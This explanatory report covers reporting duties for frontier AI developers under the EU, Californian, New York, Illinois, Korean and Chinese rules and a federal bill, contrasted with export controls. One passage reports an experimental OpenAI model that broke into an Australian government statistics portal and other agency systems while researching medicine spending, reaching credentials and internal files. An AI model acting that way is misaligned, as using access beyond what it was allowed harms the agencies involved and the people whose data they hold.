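# Government reporting requirements for developers of large AI models, and how they differ from export controls

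## What reporting duties and export controls are

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the largest general-purpose AI models. These models learn from a broad range of data and can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising contracts or helping to plan an experiment. In the past few years several governments have begun to regulate these companies, and two of their tools are reporting duties and export controls. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give a government information on a schedule or after a defined event, but the company does not have to wait for permission to act. An export control forbids sending a listed item, or releasing controlled technology, to certain foreign places, persons or uses without a licence.

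California's AI safety law, SB 53, contains a typical reporting duty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house. In the law, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not let the office block the use of a model in response to a summary. A company could therefore report a worrying risk, keep using the model, and still have met this particular duty.

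In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government used an export control, which a company can't satisfy by filing a report. The company needs a licence, and a transfer covered by the control is illegal until it has one.

Reporting duties and export controls differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A developer who has only a duty to report can go ahead, whereas an item under an export control cannot be exported.

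Some rules are close to the line between a duty to inform and a requirement to get permission. New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it builds, deploys or operates one of the biggest models in the state. This is still a duty to inform, because the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, and so gives officials nothing about the model to approve or refuse. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress is harder to classify. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of extreme harm, according to CNA, which drew on reporting by Politico. Developers could still release models by default, and the government would have to go to court to stop them.

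Reporting duties can also develop into approval requirements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched how this might happen. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later have to submit a risk assessment before it begins, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. The American state laws stop well short of requiring approval. A developer that is comfortable filing summaries might reasonably be more concerned about eventually needing permission to train a model.

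### The technical terms

A model starts as billions of numbers with no useful pattern. To train it, the developer uses computers to run data through the model, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the numbers slightly. The computers repeat this for weeks or months until the output is good. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a very large file. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's architecture (how the numbers fit together in the calculation) can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

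Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models a law covers, with cutoffs that differ from place to place. Compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about, the model's abilities, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. People often discover a model's abilities only after training has finished or the model has been released to the public.

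Most users reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, without receiving the model's weights. The user sends a prompt, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the user gets back only the answer. The developer can log what users ask, refuse some requests, and cut off a customer or a whole country. It can do none of this once someone else has a copy of the weights.

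Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. It tends to cost far less than the original run but can change a model substantially, including by removing its refusals to help with dangerous requests. California adds the compute from fine-tuning to the model's total, so a developer can't stay under the cutoff by splitting the work into stages.

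Distillation copies some of a model's ability without using its weights. Someone sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. API access is enough for this, so a rule that restricts only access to the weights does not prevent it.

Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before any public release. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the developer's own employees is therefore not deployed, however many of them use it, and a duty that began only at deployment would not cover it.

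### Why governments want information again and again

From a single filing per model, regulators would learn only what the developer knew on the day it filed. Officials also start out knowing much less than developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments had learned about the most advanced models only when a company announced them publicly or chose to tell officials beforehand. California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, and in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. These areas include how companies acquire data, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards.

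Companies already publish a good deal voluntarily. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had made it standard practice to publish a safety framework, a document on how they manage severe risks. But it also found that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore made standardised reporting mandatory and required timely notice of serious incidents so that the state could respond to them.

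A 2026 incident in Australia is a stronger argument for recurring reports than the one legislators made, though it also shows a limit of such reports. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency behind the country's Medicare health scheme, and reached source code, internal files and credentials, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records, but found that its models had also got into systems at three other Australian government organisations.

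The model took information from the portal on 18 June. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing past training and evaluation work because of a separate incident. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive that this was too slow. A filing at the time of release would not have helped, because the incident happened during internal training and evaluation.

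OpenAI didn't know for about eight weeks, and the government didn't find out for another two to six weeks after OpenAI did. A reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery, as California's does, can shorten only the second delay, which began in mid-August. To shorten the first, a government has to get the company to watch its own models more closely. Australia's ministers seem to have reached the same conclusion. The plan they announced in November combines rapid notification with security controls at every stage of development, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

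Developers also fine-tune models after release and put out new versions under the old name, and customers connect them to tools and find uses that nobody tested. Bommasani and colleagues argued that even perfect safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and that governments should therefore collect reports of harm as it arises. Officials can also use these reports to see which risks their existing powers cover and where they would need new ones.

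All of this takes developers time. Belfield thought the burden would be light, because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, they do them only once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks for their own purposes. That seems right for notices about training runs, but less obviously right for internal use, which goes on all year and may be harder for a company to cover in a periodic summary.

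### Proliferation, and why export controls aim at it

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. The word comes from nuclear policy, where governments have long tried to limit how many countries can build a bomb. In AI, it covers both a rival state that trains its own powerful model and a criminal group that obtains someone else's.

A government can impose reporting duties on companies within its reach, but a laboratory that does no business there has no reason to file anything. The government can instead withhold something the laboratory needs. It has to do so in advance, because nobody can recall a copied file, and chips shipped to another country are almost as hard to recover. This is why an export control bans exports unless the exporter has a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department,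 administers these controls for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The advanced chips used to train large models are the clearest target for export controls because they are physical, expensive and made by very few firms. Belfield compared them with nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Building on this concentration, Belfield proposed a treaty under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic rules for AI developers. Export controls would then reward countries that impose reporting duties and penalize those that don't. No such treaty exists, and the proposal assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that progress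 will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. If developers learn to do much more with fewer chips, withholding chips will achieve less.

A more ordinary way for a control to fail is diversion, where a buyer in a permitted country passes goods on to a forbidden one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. They also report that by the end of November 2026 members of Congress were pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

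Theft is another problem for export controls, especially those on model weights, because a thief can take the weights without applying for a licence. Controls on weights therefore depend on the security of the servers that hold them. When Belfield was writing in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and its own insiders.

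### Where the reporting regimes stand

The status of each regime on 6 December 2026 was as follows.

| Regime | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Enacted 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet applicable | Final version signed 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
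| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet applicable | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, in part 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | Effective 22 January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | In force | Effective 15 August 2023 |
| Australia, announced AI standards | Proposed (no draft law) | Announced 10 November 2026; no start date |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed (bill in committee) | Referred to committee 23 July 2026 |

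A law can take effect before regulators fully enforce it. South Korea's act has applied since January, but the ministry in charge is holding back most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The EU had a similar delay, which ended in August 2026 when its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California's law includes no such delay, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

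The duties in New York's act start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Large developers must register by that date, and The Paypers (2026) reported that the state has already opened the registration portal, so companies have work to do now. Illinois's law takes effect in two stages, with most of it in the first, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

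The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation, and the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and led by industry. The FRONTIER Act had got no further than referral to House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

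## Which developers and models are covered

Most of these jurisdictions identify covered models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set it at 10^26, as does the FRONTIER Act. The American texts also include a company-size test that determines how many of the duties apply.

### Counting the compute

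A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate which way to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those, N counts only the active parameters.

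Fernhill, an invented developer, trains a model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters on forty trillion (4×10^13) tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 4×10^13, or 2.4×10^26 FLOP. Fernhill then uses another 0.6×10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results, bringing the total to 3×10^26 FLOP. Fernhill has annual revenue of $2 billion and has spent $3 billion on developing AI over the past 36 months.

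Fernhill could check the 2.4×10^26 figure against its hardware. If it trained on 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 operations a second in practice, the chips together performed 4×10^19 operations a second, and the run took 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. Counting from the hardware also suits reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts and 6ND fits less well. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both methods, and the Commission asks for the answer to only two significant figures.

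Coverage can depend on whether later training counts. A second hypothetical developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP on its original run, a fifth below the 10^26 threshold. It then uses 3×10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The American definitions count both amounts, so the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is above the threshold.

### The European Union's presumption

EU law has a lower and a higher category, and the lower one is the general-purpose AI model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP qualifies if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

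Developers of models in the higher category, systemic-risk models, must assess risks and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition would be hard to apply by itself, so the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. Fernhill's model used thirty times that much compute, and the second developer's used eleven times as much.

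A provider (the EU's word for the company that puts the model on the market) can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, for a model still in training, forecasts from smaller runs. The Commission will then consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model is over the threshold. A provider cannot argue that a highly capable model should be excluded from the category because it has good mitigations, since in the Commission's view the risks are still there and still need managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

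The Commission reads "most advanced models" as a standard that rises as the best models improve, so a provider just above 10^25 should find it easier over time to show that its model is no longer among them. Fernhill would probably not succeed with that argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel set up under the Act. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which, according to Bommasani and colleagues, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and the model's reach in the EU market, where 10,000 registered business users is one marker. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. But if a company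 crosses 10^25 without telling the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, and the duties then date back to the moment of crossing.

Many companies build on somebody else's model, and these rules are unlikely to affect most of them. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a company may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes an existing one, and the Commission generally presumes a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Fernhill's model, a third is 10^26 FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own documents would use a tiny fraction of that. A company that exceeded the threshold could also take on the systemic-risk duties, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

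If the original provider does the extra work, however, the European Commission treats everything after the start of the large pre-training run as one model, so Fernhill can't start a fresh count by giving the next version a new name. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the Act differently should expect a dispute.

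### The American states and South Korea

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Both kinds of operations count, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching number formats.

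A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. Because intent counts, a developer can be covered before it reaches the threshold. Fernhill became a frontier developer when it began its run, about a month before the running total reached 10^26. California's law applied to the second developer from the first day if it always meant to add the extra 3×10^25, and otherwise only from when it decided to.

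The same wording probably doesn't cover a company that downloads another firm's frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the company used hardly any of them. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so a court would have to decide from the definition whether the company is covered.

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Fernhill, with $2 billion a year, is large. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a ten-person laboratory counts as large if its parent's revenue is above the threshold. A start-up whose revenue first passes the threshold in March stays small until the following January. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts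 about their models, but only large ones must also provide risk summaries and publish a safety framework.

New York now uses the same two numbers, but older summaries of its law can mislead because the law was amended in 2026. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also defined a large developer by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties. The amendment also dropped the cost test, which may eventually bring more developers under the law, because a run of 10^26 operations will get cheaper as chips improve but will still be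 covered.

As amended, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research on AI models, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. California's act has no such exemption for universities, though few universities could pay for a training run of this size.

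The Illinois General Assembly also copied the numbers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets 10^26 operations and $500 million, with later training included in the total. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model using the required computing power but, unlike California's definition, doesn't specify that the person must have used that much themselves. This difference could matter to companies that modify models.

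The law firm Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer has its offices (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). In effect, that means every major frontier developer in the world.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold for its safety duties to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute.

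### The three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill starts from the same 10^26 operations, again with later training included. It then sorts developers by revenue and by what they spend on AI, both added up over 36 months and together with their affiliates. The text that Representative Obernolte introduced has these tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
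|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. Fernhill's revenue of $2 billion a year comes to $6 billion over 36 months if it has been steady, which is enough for the top tier. But its $3 billion of spending is too low for that tier, so Fernhill would be a large frontier developer. It would not need the assessments by licensed outside organisations that the sponsors would require only of very large developers. The 36-month period rolls forward on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier mid-year.

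AI development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company classifies it in its accounts. Including this spending in the test changes which developers count as large. A laboratory that earns $200 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI would be large under the bill but not in California. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that has spent $400 million on AI and trained one model above 10^26 would be only a basic frontier developer under the bill, although California would count it as large.

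A laboratory with no sales would stay in the bottom tier no matter how much it spent, unless an affiliate had revenue. This seems to be a weakness, because a company could spend $5 billion on a model, use it only for its own research, and have lighter duties than a competitor that sells a chatbot.

### What compute misses

Compute is popular with lawmakers because developers can estimate it in advance and, as Bommasani and colleagues note, the methods for measuring it are fairly authoritative. Outsiders who run or monitor data centres may also be able to check the figure. This matters because when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this.

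Checks on developers' reports are still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to verify a reported compute total or find an undisclosed training run.

Even an accurate compute total can be a poor guide to what a model can do, and distillation is the clearest example. Suppose another company collects 10^13 tokens of answers from Fernhill's model and trains a model with 10^11 parameters on them. By the formula, this training takes 6×10^24 FLOP, one fiftieth of what Fernhill used, and the new model may gain a good part of the original's skill. Producing the answers takes another 2×10^25 FLOP, at about 2 operations per active parameter per token. If a regulator includes that, the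 total is 2.6×10^25, which is over the EU's threshold but far below 10^26. The American definitions do not mention compute used to generate training data.

The count also leaves out inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. Results are often much better when a developer lets a model work through a problem at length, trying several approaches and comparing them. Each token takes Fernhill's model about 2×10^12 operations, so a million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem would take about 2×10^18, which is tiny next to the training run. Bommasani and colleagues saw developers shifting effort from training to inference in 2025, and they thought this worsened the existing weaknesses of training compute as a measure.

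Efficiency gains also affect which models are covered. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today will have an equal that takes 2.5×10^25 in two years. A threshold fixed between those two figures would cover only the first model. At the same time, developers keep using more compute. Ansari puts the doubling time for the training compute of frontier systems at about six months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and American thresholds, in roughly 20 months.

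A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models trained with relatively little compute while also covering more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The EU already has the second problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

The higher threshold covers fewer models, at least for now. Crowell & Moring wrote after the Illinois law was signed in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and cited analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With 2027 only weeks away, the current number may be well above a handful. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact number, because developers often don't disclose their compute figures.

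Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not be used alone, but they would accept it as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. The EU's system works roughly this way, since the Commission can exempt a provider above the compute threshold and include one below it. Under the American state laws, a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not covered however dangerous it proves to be, and no official can extend the law to cover it.

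### Testing the model itself

Rules can instead select models by measured ability. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary review of models before release, uses a classified capability benchmark to determine which models it covers. A distilled model that scores high enough would qualify despite its small training run, while a large model with a mediocre score would not.

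Developers know much less in advance about whether a rule based on a capability benchmark will cover them. Fernhill can work out where it stands under California's law with simple arithmetic before it rents any chips. A capability benchmark gives a result only once there is a model to test, and most of the people affected by a classified benchmark can't study it. Secrecy keeps developers from tuning a model to score just below the pass mark, and a detailed public test of, say, weapons knowledge could itself help people who want to build weapons. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from repeating the test and disputing the result.

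Bommasani and colleagues found thresholds based on risk evaluations promising for laws aimed at misuse, because the evaluations measure the risk those laws address. They were unsure which evaluations were reliable enough to base legal duties on, but suggested that testing by the American and British government institutes might offer some guidance. They also liked thresholds based on a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. These have a similar timing problem, and the data can be hard to get, since the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

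### Testing the company

Some of what governments want to learn from reports concerns the company more than any one model. Poor security around the weights, careless internal use and weak risk management can affect everything a developer builds, including models it never releases. This is the best reason to base the threshold on the company. A company's spending is also harder to disguise than the compute behind a particular model, because auditors already examine its accounts. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, weight merging and similar techniques make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

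A company test would also burden small organisations less. A start-up that does one very large training run may have no compliance staff, and writing a few hundred pages of risk documentation could take its best engineers away from making the model safe.

Bommasani and colleagues doubted that ordinary measures of company size should determine which developers are covered. They argued that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by headcount beside a large manufacturer. A test based on total size could also cover enormous companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

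Under the FRONTIER Act's spending test, a manufacturer would have to spend $1 billion on AI before it counted as large. The test would not cover a small team that obtained a dangerous model cheaply. Spending thresholds cannot reliably cover such teams, and neither can compute thresholds.

The American laws and the bill all apply the company test only to developers that have already met the compute test, so they aren't really a test of one approach against the other. Revenue or spending can reduce a developer's duties but can never bring a developer under the law. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has no duties under any of the four texts if it keeps each of its models at 9×10^25 operations. To get the main benefit of a company threshold, lawmakers would have to let heavy spending on AI trigger coverage without a compute test. The California Legislature did see a gap at the other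 end, saying in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### How the thresholds can change

California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend any changes, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature amends it.

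New York and Illinois have looser versions of the same arrangement. The office that runs New York's law will include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same from 2029. By then, if training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest training runs will use more than ten times as much compute as they do now. South Korea's government can move faster because it can amend its own decree.

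The European Commission has more power over which models are covered than any of the American state agencies. It can raise or lower the 10^25 figure, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act (secondary legislation that the main law empowers it to adopt). Experts and EU governments have urged it to update the figure, but as of April it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the wider criteria for systemic risk had slipped down the list.

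Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the EU figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This would simplify compliance for developers who are also subject to the American laws. It would make no difference to Fernhill. The second developer, at 1.1×10^26, would still be covered, but only narrowly and only as long as its later training counts toward the total.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could only raise them, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Each threshold is meant to capture the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would have to take more efficient algorithms into account. If those algorithms made models dangerous at 5×10^25 operations, the compute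 threshold should be lowered, but that would require another act of Congress.

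## Registration, notifications and recurring risk reports

Once a developer knows that its model is over a threshold, it has to start filing reports. It first notifies a government that the company or the model exists. Later reports describe the model and its risks, and some are due every quarter even if the developer has released nothing new.

### Making the developer and the model known

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The provider nearly always knows in advance, because it has to reserve chips and money before a large run. Fernhill, the invented developer from the previous section, ran its chips at 4×10^19 operations a second, so its total passed 10^25 operations after 250,000 seconds, on the third day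 of a 69-day run. Fernhill had known this would happen since it drew up the budget, so its two weeks had probably run out before training started.

The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, though it can leave out trade secrets. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

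New York registers companies rather than models. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Smaller frontier developers are exempt. The system is run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

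The New York Legislature requires a developer to register by filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give every name the developer does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A developer with a publicly traded parent lists only holders of 50% or more, and the parent may be the only one. DIGIT can also require further information.

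The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or anything in the statement changes materially. It also pays a share of DIGIT's running costs. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, expressly excludes only contact details from that list, so it is unclear whether the names of a private company's investors will appear.

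The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same requirement for a statement, also from 1 January 2027, but developers there have to renew theirs every year. California has no registration. Its Office of Emergency Services may first hear from a developer when a risk summary or an incident report arrives, and it has no official list that would show who has failed to send one. The lack of a list hardly matters while only a handful of well-known companies are involved, but it would matter more if the number of models trained with over 10^26 operations reached the hundreds.

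China also requires a filing, but a company can't open its service to the public until the filing has gone through. The country's interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials have treated public chatbots in general as part of this group. For a new large model, the provider submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which examines it and passes it to the national office.

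The Chinese filing is closer to permission than to a reporting duty, because officials can delay a launch by sending the filing back or by not acting on it. A company could choose its launch date in New York but not in Shanghai. The filing also has a different purpose, which is largely to have providers assess whether their training data and their model's answers break China's content rules, including political ones. There is no compute threshold, so even a small public chatbot needs a filing, while a company could train an enormous model purely for its own use without filing under these measures.

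### Documents to keep up to date

The EU's technical documentation has no filing date. A provider has to write it, keep it current and hand it over when the AI Office or a national regulator asks. Under an annex to the AI Act, the provider describes:

- the tasks the model is meant for
- its architecture and number of parameters
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected it
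- the training compute, the training time and the energy used

Providers of systemic-risk models add their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Every provider also publishes a summary of its training content, and most have to give separate documents to companies that build products on the model.

The AI Office requests only the documents it needs, so it doesn't receive paperwork that nobody reads, and it has somewhere to start after something has gone wrong. But officials who haven't heard of a problem have little reason to request the documents that would reveal it.

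The American states rely mainly on the safety framework, which large developers must publish. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

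New York's law covers the same ten topics as California's, with slightly different wording. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. New York could argue that a framework that satisfies California is too general, so a company that wants a single framework should probably write it for New York. Illinois uses California's wording but doesn't require a framework until 1 January 2028.

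All three states let the developer decide how much risk is too much, then legally bind it to follow the framework it has written. This lets a state enforce technical commitments that its legislators could never have drafted, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken those commitments. A promise to run a named test before every release, and to delay the release if the score is above a stated figure, is much easier to break and to enforce than a promise to consider appropriate testing. The main pressure against vague commitments probably comes from publication, since researchers, journalists and competitors can see how vague a framework is.

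Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The 30 days seem to run from the change itself, so a developer could weaken a safeguard and release a model before explaining the change.

The closest European equivalent is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories can use the voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show this another way and can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a provider of a systemic-risk model writes a safety and security framework, checks at least every twelve months whether it is still adequate, and gives the AI Office each new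 version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office normally receives the full text, while the version made public in California may be redacted.

### Reports when a model comes out

Every frontier developer in California, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be very short, with little beyond what most companies would put on a product page anyway. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

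A large developer has to add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. It also has to say how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow the framework. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators for a particular model unless its framework commits it to, so it may report that none took part. The developer can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

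New York and Illinois require the same contents, except that large developers in Illinois must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. The Illinois act has no separate start date for transparency reports, so they seem to begin with most of the law on 1 January 2027. But large developers must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until a year later. A company that already has a framework for California can presumably use that one.

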